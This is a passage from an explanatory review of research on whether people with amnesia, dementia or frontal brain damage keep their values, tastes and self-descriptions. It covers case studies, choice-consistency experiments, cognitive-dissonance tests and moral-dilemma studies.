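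The two explanations have different implications for values. If D.B. was recalling a stored description of himself, its match with his daughter's view suggests only that he had not changed much since he formed it. If he was consulting his present reactions, his answers came directly from dispositions he still had. The study does not show which explanation is right, because his past and present characters were apparently similar. Telling them apart requires a patient whose character has changed.

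### When the description goes out of date

K.R., a 76-year-old retired school counsellor with severe Alzheimer's disease, could not name a pencil and sometimes believed that her late husband was alive. She scored 9 out of 30 on a standard test of mental function, where a score below 23 is abnormal. Klein, Cosmides and Costabile (2003), in *Preserved Knowledge of Self in a Case of Alzheimer's Dementia*, asked her whether each trait on a list described her, then asked again two weeks later. Her two sets of answers were very consistent, with a correlation of 0.86. But her answers correlated at only 0.31 with her daughter's description of her and −0.11 with her caregiver's, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

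K.R.'s family said the disease had changed her personality dramatically, so the researchers asked her daughter to rate her again, this time as she had been before she fell ill. The correlation between the daughter's ratings and K.R.'s own rose to 0.59. When K.R.'s son-in-law rated her earlier personality, the correlation was 0.79. K.R. was accurately describing the personality she had before her illness.

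Her knowledge of other people showed the same pattern. She described her daughter well, with a correlation of 0.65. But she had met her caregiver only after the dementia began. After two and a half years, her ratings of him had a correlation of only 0.18 with his ratings of himself. Two healthy women in the same home, who had known him for about as long, described him well (0.73 and 0.68). K.R. had apparently kept what she learned about people before her illness but lost the ability to add to it.

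K.R. still described herself as she had been before her character changed, so a researcher who had only questioned her would have concluded that Alzheimer's disease had not affected her personality. Her case also counts against the idea that patients always answer by consulting their present reactions, since doing so would have led her to describe her present self.

The evidence about K.R.'s earlier self is weak in one respect, because it comes from relatives looking back. People may flatter both themselves and a parent they are remembering from before dementia, which would produce some agreement even if neither description were accurate. Klein and colleagues checked for this with D.B. but did not report the same check for K.R.

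A larger study, *Who Are You?*, found a similar pattern in people without dementia. It followed seven patients with severe anterograde amnesia after damage to their medial temporal lobes, the region that includes the hippocampus. They completed the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire about extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness, five times over a year. Their self-ratings were stable but differed from their caregivers' ratings of them. The gap shrank when the caregivers rated the patients as they had been before the brain damage.

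The likely reason is that the patients formed their self-descriptions before the damage and could not revise them afterwards, even if they had changed as their caregivers reported. For example, a sociable woman might become withdrawn after an illness. If her memory were normal, she would notice over the following months that she kept turning down invitations, and would eventually stop thinking of herself as sociable. But with anterograde amnesia she forgets each refusal, so she still calls herself sociable every time a researcher asks. Her answers stay the same over a year because of her memory loss, so they are not evidence that her character is stable.

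K.C. does not fit this explanation, because the traits he reported to Tulving were those of his new, quieter personality. In *On the Acquisition of Knowledge About Personality Traits*, Klein, Cosmides and colleagues (2004) suggest that people can revise their self-descriptions as events happen, without needing to recall the events later. K.C. had lived with his new personality for years by then and could learn some facts through heavy repetition, so he may have learned the new description from his family. Or he may have answered from how he felt at the time. No study has shown why he updated his self-description when K.R. and the seven patients apparently did not.

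People can even build a self-description without ever having had normal memory for events. R.J., a 21-year-old man with autism, recalled events from his life about as poorly as patients with classic amnesia, and had probably never been able to do better. His ratings of his own traits were as consistent as those of healthy people with similar IQs (0.86 compared with 0.78), and they matched his mother's ratings of him about as well as other sons' ratings matched their mothers' (correlations of 0.56 and 0.50). His answers to questions about ordinary objects, such as whether a lemon is sour, were much more unusual. They had correlations of only 0.18 to 0.33 with other people's answers, which agreed with one another at about 0.8. Unlike K.C., W.J. and D.B., R.J. almost certainly could not have formed his self-description from memories he later lost.

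### Whether the character itself survives

Evidence about character has to come from how patients behave, and researchers have collected much less of it. *Memory as Social Glue* describes D.A., who in 1993 caught a viral brain infection that damaged both hippocampi and several neighbouring regions. He had to give up his professional career, but he remained warm and gregarious, valued his wife, children and friends, and used humour to cover for his memory loss. His case is a better example of preserved values than anything in the questionnaires, although it rests on a short clinical description with no measurements from before the illness.

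The same paper, *Memory as Social Glue*, also describes H.C., a young woman whose hippocampi were abnormally small, probably because she was deprived of oxygen when she was a week old. She never developed normal memory for events, but she finished an ordinary secondary school, liked reading fiction, told jokes very animatedly and had become engaged to be married. Her case suggests that a person can acquire tastes and attachments without being able to recall the occasions that formed them. It isn't evidence about whether people keep their values after losing their memories, because she had few memories of events to lose.

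Other patients changed. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, close relatives rated how the personalities of five patients with damage to both hippocampi had changed since they fell ill. The relatives, who had known the patients for 32 years on average, reported the largest change in how easily the patients felt overwhelmed, followed by how dependent they were on others. The patients differed widely. Neither change necessarily involves values. A man who cannot remember what he agreed to that morning has good reason to feel overwhelmed and depend on his wife, even if he cares about the same things as before.

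Findings on empathy are harder to explain in this way. *Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia* reports that patients scored lower than healthy people on some questionnaires about understanding and sharing other people's feelings. Amnesia may have distorted their answers, because saying how they usually respond to a friend in distress may require recalling an occasion. But family members' ratings largely agreed with the patients' own, and some were slightly lower. If the damage caused the difference, it weakened a disposition that most people would count among a person's values. But the study compared patients with other people, not with their own past selves, so some may always have been less empathetic.

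The clearest counterexample is S.G., who lost his memory of his past after his brain was deprived of oxygen but could still form new memories. He had loved basketball all his life. After the injury he quickly relearned facts about the sport and could explain its rules, but he talked about it with no sign of personal involvement. Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues (2023) found that he was also less certain than other people about his own traits. Healthy people, and two patients with brain damage but intact memory of the past, were better at recognising trait words they had judged in relation to themselves than words they had judged in relation to someone else. S.G. showed no such advantage.

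S.G. seems to have lost both a value and part of his self-description. His enthusiasm may have depended on his memories of playing and watching, as the construction view suggests. But a shortage of oxygen can harm many parts of the brain, so the injury may have damaged his capacity for enthusiasm separately from his memory. It would help to know whether he stopped caring about everything he used to enjoy or only about the things he had forgotten.

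### New feelings about people and films

Patients with amnesia can form new likings for people they do not remember. Marcia Johnson, Jung Kim and Gail Risse showed this in 1985 with patients who had Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking. *The Role of Forgetting in Undermining Good Intentions* (Olson, Heberlein and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment. Each patient saw the faces of two men and heard stories in which one had done noble things, such as saving someone's life, and the other had done bad things, such as abusing his wife. On three occasions, from two hours to 20 days later, the researchers showed the patients the faces again and asked which man they liked better and which was nicer. The patients recalled almost nothing about either man, but between 78% and 89% preferred the good one, compared with the 50% expected from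 guessing.

Two later studies had similar results. Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio arranged for one experimenter to be consistently kind to an amnesic patient over several days, another to be neutral and a third to be curt. The patient did not recall meeting any of them, but liked the kind one best and the curt one least. This patient had lost both hippocampi and also both amygdalae, which are usually associated with emotion. Alexander Todorov and Ingrid Olson paired faces with single sentences about kind, disgusting or aggressive acts. A patient with damage to both hippocampi kept feelings about the faces that matched the sentences.

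All of these feelings were newly learned. They are also indirect evidence that an older value survived, since a patient who no longer minded cruelty would presumably not have come to dislike the cruel man. But almost everyone objects to cruelty. To show that a particular person had kept his own values, a study would have to use stories that people disagree about.

A feeling that isn't directed at a person can also outlast the event that caused it. In *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, Justin Feinstein and colleagues at the University of Iowa showed film clips to five patients with severe amnesia from hippocampal damage. On one day the clips were sad, including a funeral from *Steel Magnolias*, and on another they were funny. When tested five to ten minutes after the clips, the patients remembered few details, if any. Yet 20 to 30 minutes after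 the clips, they still reported the mood the films had put them in.

Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event* adds that the patients' happiness lasted about as long as that of healthy viewers, but their sadness lasted longer. One patient said she did not need to know why she was happy, but when she was sad she kept searching for the cause. Someone who remembers the film, by contrast, can tell herself it was only a film. The experiment shows that emotions can persist without recall, as the non-declarative explanation of likings requires. But a mood that lasts half an hour is not a value, and Feinstein's patients were not choosing or ranking anything.

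The feelings that remain after forgetting may also differ from the judgement a person would make while remembering the facts. Olson and colleagues tested this in people with normal memory. They showed 23 students photographs of men, each with a sentence about something the man had done or something that had happened to him. One lucky man had found $5 on the ground, and one unlucky man had spent three hours stuck in a lift. On a scale from 1 to 6, the students liked the unlucky men slightly more than the lucky ones (4.00 compared with 3.79). Other students, who had to hold a visual pattern in mind at the same time, did not show this preference. After a delay, when people's memory of who had suffered what had faded, both younger and older adults preferred the lucky men.

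The students' sympathy seems to have depended on remembering why a man deserved it. Once that memory faded, they probably kept only a pleasant or unpleasant association with his face. The patients' answers in the Korsakoff study cannot show whether they had kept a moral judgement or only such associations, because a man who saves lives both deserves to be liked and has pleasant associations. A story about a kind man whose house had burned down might have separated the two, since he would deserve to be liked but have unpleasant associations.

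### Voting on forgotten positions

The voting study by Coronel and colleagues uses questions on which people disagree. The researchers surveyed the political views of four patients with anterograde amnesia. They then showed each patient photographs of invented candidates and described their positions on important issues, with one candidate's positions chosen to be closest to the patient's own views. After a distracting task, the patients voted. Coronel and colleagues report that the patients could not remember where the candidates stood but consistently voted for those whose positions they favoured.

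Each patient had a different target, so a general preference for pleasant positions cannot explain the votes. If lingering feelings guided the votes, as Coronel suggests in the American Journal of Political Science, each vote combined a newly learned feeling about a face with a political view the patient already held.

The study is weaker evidence that political views survive the loss of event memory. The patients had anterograde amnesia, so they may still have remembered much of their lives before the injury, including family arguments about politics or the first election they voted in. The researchers also surveyed the patients' views after the injury, so the experiment would have worked equally well if those views had changed. A stronger test would use patients who had lost memory of the events of their whole lives, as K.C. had, and compare their present views with records from before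 the injury, such as party membership or letters. The study also had only four patients, so it is hard to say how common the ability is.

### Tastes and patience

Tastes are easier to study because a researcher can ask for the same rating twice. The psychologist Rachel Newson and colleagues showed people with dementia photographs of common things, such as ice cream and puppies, asked how much they liked each one, and repeated the task later. According to the University of Bristol's *Memory, attitudes and opinions*, the patients' ratings were more stable than guesses would have been, but less stable than those of similar people without dementia.

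A patient's ratings could vary because her tastes were drifting or because she was using the scale less carefully. Two sessions are not enough to tell which. With five or six, drift would make ratings given months apart differ more than ratings given a week apart, while carelessness would make them differ by about the same amount regardless of the interval. Some of the healthy people could also remember their first ratings and repeat them, which would make them more consistent even if their tastes were no more stable.

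Studies of art appear to give similar or better results. In *I Know What I Like*, Andrea Halpern and colleagues (2008) asked patients with Alzheimer's disease for their preferences among paintings on postcards, in three styles, and asked again two weeks later. The patients did not remember the paintings, but their preferences were about as stable as those of healthy people of the same age. Since they could not have been repeating remembered answers, this is good evidence that their taste persisted without memory of the first session. However, two weeks is a short time, and the patients were already ill at the first session, so the study does not show that they liked the same paintings before they had the disease.

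Donna Kwan, Carl Craver, Shayna Rosenbaum and colleagues found that K.C. had a normal willingness to wait for a larger sum of money. This surprised researchers who thought that people resist an immediate reward by picturing what they will do with the later one. K.C. could neither recall events from his past nor picture events in his future. He could not imagine how he would spend the money or explain why he preferred to wait for it. Yet his choices were orderly, so he must have been weighing amounts and delays in some other way.

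K.C.'s choices show that he had a preference, but not that it had survived his amnesia. Nobody measured his patience before the accident, when he was a daredevil and may well have taken the money at once.

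## Choices and judgements that suffer after hippocampal damage

K.C. made orderly choices about money without recalling any event from his life. Other patients with hippocampal damage choose less reliably than healthy people, even between familiar snacks. The construction view predicts this, because it holds that people work out what they want partly from memory. But these patients may still like what they always liked and only act on it less reliably.

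### Circular choices between candy bars

Enkavi and colleagues looked for this kind of unreliability in 31 epilepsy patients with a scarred hippocampus, 22 on one side of the brain and nine on both. They compared these patients with 30 healthy people and 30 people whose epilepsy came from damage outside the temporal lobes. The second comparison matters because seizures and the drugs that control them might themselves affect choices. Everyone saw pictures of 20 candy bars in all 190 possible pairs and picked one bar from each pair. They knew they would receive the bar they had picked in one randomly drawn pair, so they had a reason to choose what they wanted.

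A person's choices are transitive if they fit a single ranking. Someone who picks Rolo over Bounty and Bounty over Mars should also pick Rolo over Mars. If she picks Mars instead, her choices are circular, and no ranking fits them. Twenty bars make 1,140 sets of three, and the researchers counted how many of each person's sets were circular. The average was 6.07% (about 69 sets) for the patients with hippocampal damage, 3.37% (about 38) for the other epilepsy patients and 2.75% (about 31) for the healthy people.

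These percentages look small until one works out what random choice would produce. Three bars make three pairs, and each pair has two possible outcomes, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns of choice. Someone who tossed a coin every time would produce all eight equally often. Six of them fit a ranking, because there are six ways to put three bars in order. The other two are circles:

- Rolo beats Bounty, Bounty beats Mars, and Mars beats Rolo.
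- Bounty beats Rolo, Mars beats Bounty, and Rolo beats Mars.

Random choice therefore gives circles in two of eight cases, or 25%. The hippocampal patients were about a quarter of the way from perfect consistency to random choice. They also varied widely, and their median of 4.56% was well below their average, so a few very inconsistent patients account for part of the difference.

Enkavi and colleagues then simulated people who score each bar and tend to pick the one with the higher score. The score is (1 − *α*)*u* + *αε*, where *u* is how much the person actually likes the bar, *ε* is a random error, and *α* is the share of the score that comes from error. The simulated people produced as many circles as the patients when *α* was about 0.3, which suggests that about 30% of a patient's score for a bar was error and the rest reflected liking. An error rarely changes the choice when a person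 likes one bar far more than the other, so this is different from choosing at random 30% of the time.

Circles can become more common without any change in taste. Suppose a woman likes Rolo more than Bounty by 2 units and Bounty more than Mars by 2 units, and so likes Rolo more than Mars by 4. If her choices follow the same formula as the choices between apples and pears, 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), she picks Rolo over Bounty 88% of the time, Bounty over Mars 88% of the time, and Rolo over Mars 98.2% of the time. The chance that she picks Rolo over Bounty, Bounty over Mars and Mars over Rolo is 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.018. The chance of the opposite circle, in which she reverses all three choices, is 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.982, and the two chances add up to about 2.8%. If damage weakens the influence of every difference by 30%, but she still likes Rolo best and Mars least, her three chances drop to 80%, 80% and 94%,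 and the chance of a circle rises to 7.4%.

Forgetting earlier answers does not seem to explain why patients produced more circles. If healthy people had stayed consistent by remembering, for example, that they had picked Rolo over Bounty, they should have produced fewer circles as the session went on, and they did not. Circles were more common when the three choices were far apart in the session, but this was equally true of patients and everyone else. Haste does not explain the difference either, since the patients took longer to choose than the other groups, and slow choices were more likely than quick ones to form part of a circle.

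The researchers could measure the hippocampi on brain scans in 16 patients with damage on one side. Patients whose two hippocampi differed more in size produced more circles (correlation 0.68). This supports the idea that the hippocampal damage itself was responsible, though 16 patients are too few for a precise estimate.

The study's control task is its weakest part. Enkavi and colleagues wanted to show that the patients had trouble with preferences in particular and could otherwise compare things well, so they had the same people pick the larger of two numbers between 1 and 20. The hippocampal patients' answers were circular in 0.50% of sets, compared with 1.00% for the other epilepsy patients and 0.14% for healthy people. But seeing that 12 is larger than 7 is much easier than deciding between two chocolate bars, and many people made no mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that the patients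 might have done badly on any difficult comparison.

### Slower choices between foods

Akram Bakkour and colleagues used a harder control task in *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*. They tested six patients with severe amnesia, from causes including a stroke, a brain infection and a lack of oxygen, and 14 healthy people of similar age, education and verbal ability. In the control task, each person watched a cloud of flickering blue and yellow dots and judged which colour was more common. The mix of colours ranged from obviously uneven to almost even. The patients were about as accurate and as fast as the healthy people.

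For the main task, each person first named 30 foods from pictures and rated how much they would like to eat each one, from 0 to 10. The researchers left out any food a person did not recognise, so that forgetting what a food was would not look like an odd preference. Each person then chose between two foods in each of 210 pairs. The patients took almost twice as long to choose as the healthy people, and they more often picked the food they had rated lower. A general weakness at hard comparisons is unlikely to explain this, because the patients had performed normally on the difficult dot displays.

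The patients' choices still largely followed their own ratings. The further apart they had rated two foods, the more reliably they picked the higher-rated one, although the same gap in ratings affected their choices less than it affected those of healthy people. They also used the rating scale much as healthy people did, which suggests that they still had strong likes and dislikes.

The patients chose more slowly but no better, which fits the idea that they kept searching for evidence they could not find. Bakkour and colleagues suggest that they then relied on a rougher sense of how good each food was. The researchers also consider a simpler strategy, in which a person quickly takes any food they love or rejects any they hate, and hesitates over the rest. The timing of the patients' choices partly fitted this strategy, while the healthy people's choices fitted gradual weighing of evidence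 much better.

Brain scans of 30 healthy young adults are consistent with this. The hippocampus was more active when they took longer to choose between snacks, and this link was stronger than in the dot task. The link appeared in parts of the hippocampus that were also active when the same people recognised objects they had seen two days earlier.

The patients' choices may also have matched their ratings less well because their ratings were noisier than other people's, since rating a food also requires judging how good it is. Their choices would then have looked inconsistent even if they had chosen well. Noisy ratings cannot produce circles, because researchers find circles in the choices alone. The two studies are therefore stronger together than separately, because the candy-bar study shows inconsistency without relying on ratings, and the food study shows that the inconsistency does not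 extend to every hard comparison.

Neither study has a record of what the patients liked before their illness. A man who had loved strawberries but now preferred crisps would look consistent in both, provided he stuck to his new taste.

### Whether people come to like what they chose

Psychologists have believed since the 1950s that choosing can also change a preference. Someone who hesitates between two holidays and picks Rio over Cairo will often rate Rio higher afterwards and Cairo lower. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, giving up something attractive is uncomfortable, and the person reduces the discomfort by coming to think less of it.

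If people change their ratings to fit their choices by recalling and justifying those choices, patients who forget their choices should not do so. In 2001, Matthew Lieberman and colleagues reported that amnesic patients did change their ratings, even for choices they had forgotten. This suggested that people's actions can reshape their values even when they don't remember acting. In *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* (2017), Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues argue that a statistical flaw produced the result.

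Keith Chen and Jane Risen had identified the flaw in the standard experiment, in which people rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Ratings are imprecise. Suppose a woman's settled liking is 6 out of 8 for Rio and 4 for Cairo, but she happens to rate both at 5 the first time. She will probably choose Rio, because she likes it better. When she rates them again, her ratings will on average be close to 6 and 4. Rio has gone up by about a point and Cairo down by the same amount, as dissonance theory predicts, although her likings have not changed. Her choice reflected a difference that the first ratings did not show. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by one nearer the average.

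The remedy is to have people rate some items twice before they choose between them. A later choice cannot have caused a change between two earlier ratings, so any gap that opens between the ratings of the chosen and rejected items must come from the flaw. If choosing has a real effect, the gap should be larger for items rated once before the choice and once after it.

Chammat and colleagues ran this version with photographs of holiday destinations, testing 12 patients and 12 healthy people of similar age. The patients had mild cognitive impairment, which is memory loss less severe than dementia, caused in their case by degenerative disease. At the end, everyone saw the destinations again and said whether they had chosen or rejected each one. A choice counted as remembered only if the person was right about both destinations in the pair.

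The patients' ratings shifted strongly towards the places they had chosen, as those of Lieberman's patients had. But for forgotten choices, the shift was no larger when they chose between the two ratings than when they chose after both. Patients and healthy people showed a real effect of choosing only for choices they remembered. For the patients' forgotten choices, the data were about 4.4 times as likely if choosing had no effect as if it had one, which is moderate evidence against the 2001 finding.

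However, this test was less decisive than it looks. The patients' hippocampi had shrunk only moderately, so they were not amnesic in the way K.C. was. Their memory scores were also very close to chance. A person who guesses has a one in two chance of being right about each destination, and so a one in four chance of being right about both. The patients were right about 26.8% of pairs, compared with 36.3% for the healthy people. If the patients guessed whenever they did not remember, they remembered only about 2% of pairs (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.25 ≈ 0.27), and most of the choices counted as "remembered" were lucky guesses.

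Chammat and colleagues tried to deal with this by counting a choice as remembered only if the patient was right and said he was sure. The pattern stayed the same. But some of the patients' confidence may have come from what they liked. For example, a patient may have forgotten choosing Rio but come to like it more because she chose it. If asked whether she chose it, she may reason that she must have, and feel sure. The researchers would then count a preference that changed without memory as one that changed with it. They reduced this risk by pairing places that people had initially rated about equally, but a preference that changed after the choice could still influence the patient's answer.

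Two further experiments in the same paper support the memory explanation, in which people recall a past choice and then adjust their rating to match it. Twenty healthy young adults showed the effect only for choices they remembered, and their left hippocampus was more active for those items during the second rating. The researchers also recorded from electrodes near the left hippocampus in six epilepsy patients. In the four whose ratings showed the effect, activity there followed the same pattern 200 to 600 milliseconds after a destination appeared, before they gave a rating. The other two showed the pattern in neither their ratings nor their recordings.

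If Chammat and colleagues are right, amnesia stops people from coming to like something because they chose it. This kind of liking may depend on knowing what one chose. People can form some other new likings without recall, since patients with Korsakoff's syndrome came to like a man because of good deeds they had forgotten. A patient with amnesia might have steadier tastes than other people in this respect, because his past choices would not keep changing what he likes.

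### Gambling and waiting

In the Iowa Gambling Task, a person starts with $2,000 of play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. She isn't told which decks pay best and has to find out by drawing from them. According to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*, cards from two of the decks win $100 each, but occasional penalties lead to a net loss of $250 over ten cards. Cards from the other two win only $50 each, but their penalties are smaller, so ten cards bring a net gain of $250. Most healthy people try all four decks and gradually settle on the two with smaller prizes.

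Patients with hippocampal damage don't settle on any deck, according to a review by McCormick and colleagues. But their skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with emotional arousal, increases both before they draw a card and when they see the result. They seem to care about winning and losing but not to learn which decks lead to each.

The patients did no better when the researchers removed a six-second delay between draws, even though severe amnesia would be expected to cause trouble when a player has to wait between cards. Rubin, Watson and colleagues (2014) offer a possible reason in *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior*. They argue that the hippocampus links separate pieces of an experience and lets people recombine them, and that patients can have trouble with this over very short delays, or even when everything they need is in front of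 them. A player has to connect each deck with a mixture of wins and penalties and keep revising the connection, so a shorter wait may not help much.

*Decision-Making Under Ambiguity or Risk in Individuals With Alzheimer's Disease* reports how patients with mild cognitive impairment played the Iowa task, a card game in which players must learn the odds, and a dice game in which the odds are known. Unlike healthy people, they did not improve at the card game, but they played the dice game normally. Patients with Alzheimer's disease did badly at both, perhaps because the disease also affects planning and emotional control. The patients with milder impairment probably wanted to win as much as anyone else and could act on that wish when they knew the odds.

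The gambling task is therefore poor evidence that hippocampal damage changes what people value. A player who wants money but does not know which decks pay best will spread her draws over all four, and so will a player who does not care about money. A researcher could tell them apart by labelling each deck with its average payoff. If the patient then switched to the better decks, she had wanted to win but lacked the information.

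Decisions about waiting for money show a similar limit. McCormick and colleagues report that patients with hippocampal damage, like K.C., are generally as willing as healthy people to wait for a larger sum. Healthy people become more willing to wait if they first imagine using the later reward, such as spending $42 at a theatre in two months. Asking the patients to do this does not have the same effect, presumably because they cannot imagine the event.

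### Harming one person to save others

Suzanne Corkin, who studied Henry Molaison for decades, described him as altruistic, with high moral standards. When she asked him about William Scoville, the surgeon whose operation had caused his amnesia, Molaison said he was glad that what Scoville learned from him had helped other people. This is good anecdotal evidence that moral concern can survive severe amnesia, but Corkin did not test how Molaison weighed one moral concern against another.

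*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* compared five men whose hippocampi had shrunk after encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, with 11 healthy men. The researchers read 50 short stories with them. In one, the captain of a submarine trapped under ice has too little oxygen for the whole crew. One man is already dying of his injuries, and the others will survive only if the captain shoots him. In 13 of the stories, including this one, a person must do something terrible to prevent something worse. The patients approved of the harmful act in 33.8% of these 13 stories, compared with 65.0% for the healthy men.

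A judgement is utilitarian if it depends on which act has the best results, and deontological if it rests on a duty or prohibition, such as a rule against killing. The patients gave more deontological answers, but only in these hard cases. Both groups almost always refused to do terrible things for selfish reasons, such as leaving an injured hiker by the road to protect a car's leather seats. They also gave similar answers about milder matters, such as keeping the cash from a lost wallet, and about stories with no moral content. The patients had evidently followed the stories and kept them in mind.

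Afterwards, the healthy men said they had pictured the hard cases vividly. They described feeling horror at the thought of killing, then thinking about the lives it would save. The patients mostly said they had gone by gut feeling and had not pictured the scenes in much detail. The researchers conclude that people need to imagine the good outcome before it can compete with their immediate revulsion. On this explanation, a patient may care about the submarine's crew as much as anyone, but he cannot imagine their rescue as vividly as he feels that shooting a man is wrong.

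Skin-conductance measurements showed that the patients were more aroused than the healthy men during every kind of story, including one about how to harvest the most turnips. Their illness may have made them more emotional in general, which could have led them to refuse even if they had imagined the outcomes well.

Verfaellie, Hunsberger and Keane (2021), in *Episodic processes in moral decisions*, found a similar tendency in other patients with amnesia. Most were less willing than healthy people to accept a harmful act for the sake of a greater good, and they rated such acts as more emotionally intense. To test the explanation about imagination, the researchers asked some questions in personal terms, which should encourage people to imagine themselves in the scene, and others in abstract terms. They expected the patients to differ from healthy people only on the personal questions, but the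 wording made no difference to either group. The study therefore confirms the tendency to refuse but gives little support to the explanation about imagination, although the researchers still think that imagining outcomes is necessary for judging such acts.

Research on K.C. and similar patients suggests otherwise. McCormick and colleagues acknowledge conflicting evidence on moral dilemmas, and *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia* (Craver and Keven, 2016) examined people who had lost episodic memory. K.C.'s moral decisions appear to have been largely normal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that hippocampal damage by itself makes people refuse. The five men with encephalitis had hippocampi that were on average about 17% smaller than normal on the left and 12% smaller on the right, while K.C. had lost more than 80% on each side. If refusals increased with the damage, he should have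 refused far more often than they did.

The conflict has at least two possible explanations. The five men all had the same illness, and it may have affected their emotions in ways that a scan of the hippocampus can't show. Or K.C.'s other injuries may have hidden the effect of his hippocampal damage. He had lost tissue on the underside of his frontal lobes, and damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex makes people more willing to sacrifice one person for many, so the two injuries may have pushed his judgements in opposite directions. A larger group of patients with different illnesses and no frontal damage would help decide between these explanations.

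The amygdala, which lies next to the hippocampus, also affects these judgements. The one patient in Verfaellie's study who did not share the others' reluctance had damage that extended into the amygdala on both sides. But in *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022) tested five people with damage to only one part of the amygdala, and they refused to sacrifice one person even to save thousands. A refusal to harm is therefore not specific to hippocampal damage. Perhaps the part these five people had lost helps people to take outcomes into account, while the rest of the amygdala produces the revulsion.

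Patients with hippocampal damage plainly still mind wrongdoing. McCormick and colleagues describe an experiment in which such patients learned that someone had done something wrong, and changed their opinion of his character even more than healthy people did. Their refusals in the dilemmas do not show that they had stopped caring about other people. Compared with healthy people, they may have had a stronger aversion to causing harm, a weaker concern for the people who would be saved, or an equal concern that they could not apply to the decision. Varying the number of lives at stake could help narrow down these explanations. A patient who refuses to kill one person to save five but agrees to do it to save 500 is still weighing lives, though he needs more of them to overcome his reluctance.

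### Telling a lost value from a noisy choice

A researcher can tell a changed value from a noisy choice by asking the same question many times. Suppose a man likes apples more than pears but now picks the apple only 73% of the time. An observer who saw him pick a pear once might conclude that his taste had changed. Over 21 choices, though, he would have about a 99% chance of picking apples more often than pears, because random errors tend to cancel out. If he had come to prefer pears, repetition would show that just as clearly.

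Both food studies used enough different pairs to recover a ranking from the patients' choices as a whole, although neither showed the patients the same pair twice. In the candy-bar study, the patients' choices were consistent with a ranking in about 94% of sets of three bars. In the other study, their choices tracked the differences between their own ratings of the foods. The patients still had preferences but used them less reliably than other people did.

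It is harder to rule out that the patients cared less about everything. Suppose a woman's liking for apples over pears drops from 2 units to 1 because she cares less about food. She will then pick the apple 73% of the time, as she would if her liking were still 2 and damage had halved its influence. The 30% noise estimate comes from choices alone, so it cannot separate these two cases. S.G. could explain basketball but no longer seemed to care about it, so a loss of enthusiasm after such an injury is possible.

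Other measures can help to separate these explanations. Someone who had stopped caring about food would probably give most foods a similar rating and choose quickly, because the choice would matter little to them. Bakkour's patients used the whole scale and took almost twice as long as healthy people to choose, which looks more like an effort to find the better option than like indifference. A more direct test would let patients taste both foods just before choosing. If their choices then became as consistent as other people's, their likings had been intact but they had been unable to retrieve them. If their choices stayed erratic, the damage had probably weakened the likings themselves or the process of comparing them.

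## Brain damage that changes character and spares memory for events

Patients with hippocampal damage mostly keep their preferences, even if they act on them less reliably. If values are separate from memory for events, there should also be people who remember their lives but no longer care or behave as they did. The separate-systems and evaluation-circuit views both predict that such people exist. Most of the patients who might fit this description have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

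### E.V.R. and other adults

The first famous candidate for this kind of damage was Phineas Gage. After an iron bar went through the front of his brain in 1848, his friends said he was "no longer Gage", but nobody could test him with modern methods. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a better-documented patient, E.V.R. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) retells the patient's history.

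E.V.R. had been careful and responsible at home and at work. When he was 35, surgery for a brain tumour damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides. He then lost his job because he was unreliable and disorganised, and went bankrupt after an ill-advised business venture. His long marriage ended, he soon began a brief relationship with a disreputable partner, and he eventually had to move in with his parents. Yet he did as well as or better than other people on almost every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and planning.

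Eslinger and Damasio called his condition "acquired sociopathy", a name that suggests more malice than most of these patients show. Adults with this kind of damage seldom steal or attack anyone, and they usually hurt themselves most.

E.V.R.'s bad decisions do not prove that his values had changed, because he may have wanted a steady job and a happy marriage as much as ever but lost the ability to plan for them. Schneider and Koenigs describe several studies that support this reading. Patients with ventromedial damage proposed fewer workable solutions when they had to search for an apartment, calm an angry friend at a party or deal with a restaurant bill they could not pay.

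Other results suggest that the damage also affects what patients want. In one experiment, people ate a food until they were full and then chose what to have next. Healthy people switched to something else, but patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing the food they had just filled up on. These patients are also less willing than other people to wait for a larger reward, whereas K.C., who had almost no hippocampus left, was as willing to wait as other people.

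Patients show a similar contrast on the Iowa Gambling Task. Those with hippocampal damage sweat before they draw a card but do not learn which decks are bad, while those with ventromedial damage keep drawing from the bad decks and do not sweat beforehand. Damasio and Antoine Bechara suggested that patients with ventromedial damage still react to a loss when it happens but no longer react to the prospect of one. This would explain how a man could be upset by one bankruptcy and still take the next risk calmly.

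However, the evidence that these patients feel less is mixed. A 2004 study found that they felt little regret when the gamble they had turned down would have paid better. A 2014 study by other researchers found normal regret in patients whose damage stayed within the ventromedial region, but reduced regret in patients with damage to the neighbouring lateral orbitofrontal cortex. Damage to this neighbouring region may therefore explain some of the blunted feeling that researchers have attributed to ventromedial damage.

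### What these patients remember and know

Gage recognised his mother and uncle two weeks after his accident and recalled several visitors, as McCormick and colleagues point out. Henry Molaison could not learn who his carers were in the same length of time. But ventromedial damage sometimes impairs memory for events, and a few early studies of patients with large frontal injuries reported severe amnesia.

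How well patients with ventromedial damage recall events depends partly on how researchers test them. In one study, they picked a single moment from a remembered event and described it in as much detail as healthy people did. Patients with damage to the inner temporal lobes could not do this. In another study, patients with ventromedial damage described whole events lasting minutes or hours and left out much of what had happened. They probably have difficulty searching for memories and putting them in order, which is different from K.C.'s total loss. This difficulty could still affect their conduct. For example, a man who remembers lending money to a friend, but does not think of it when the friend asks again, will seem to have stopped caring about money.

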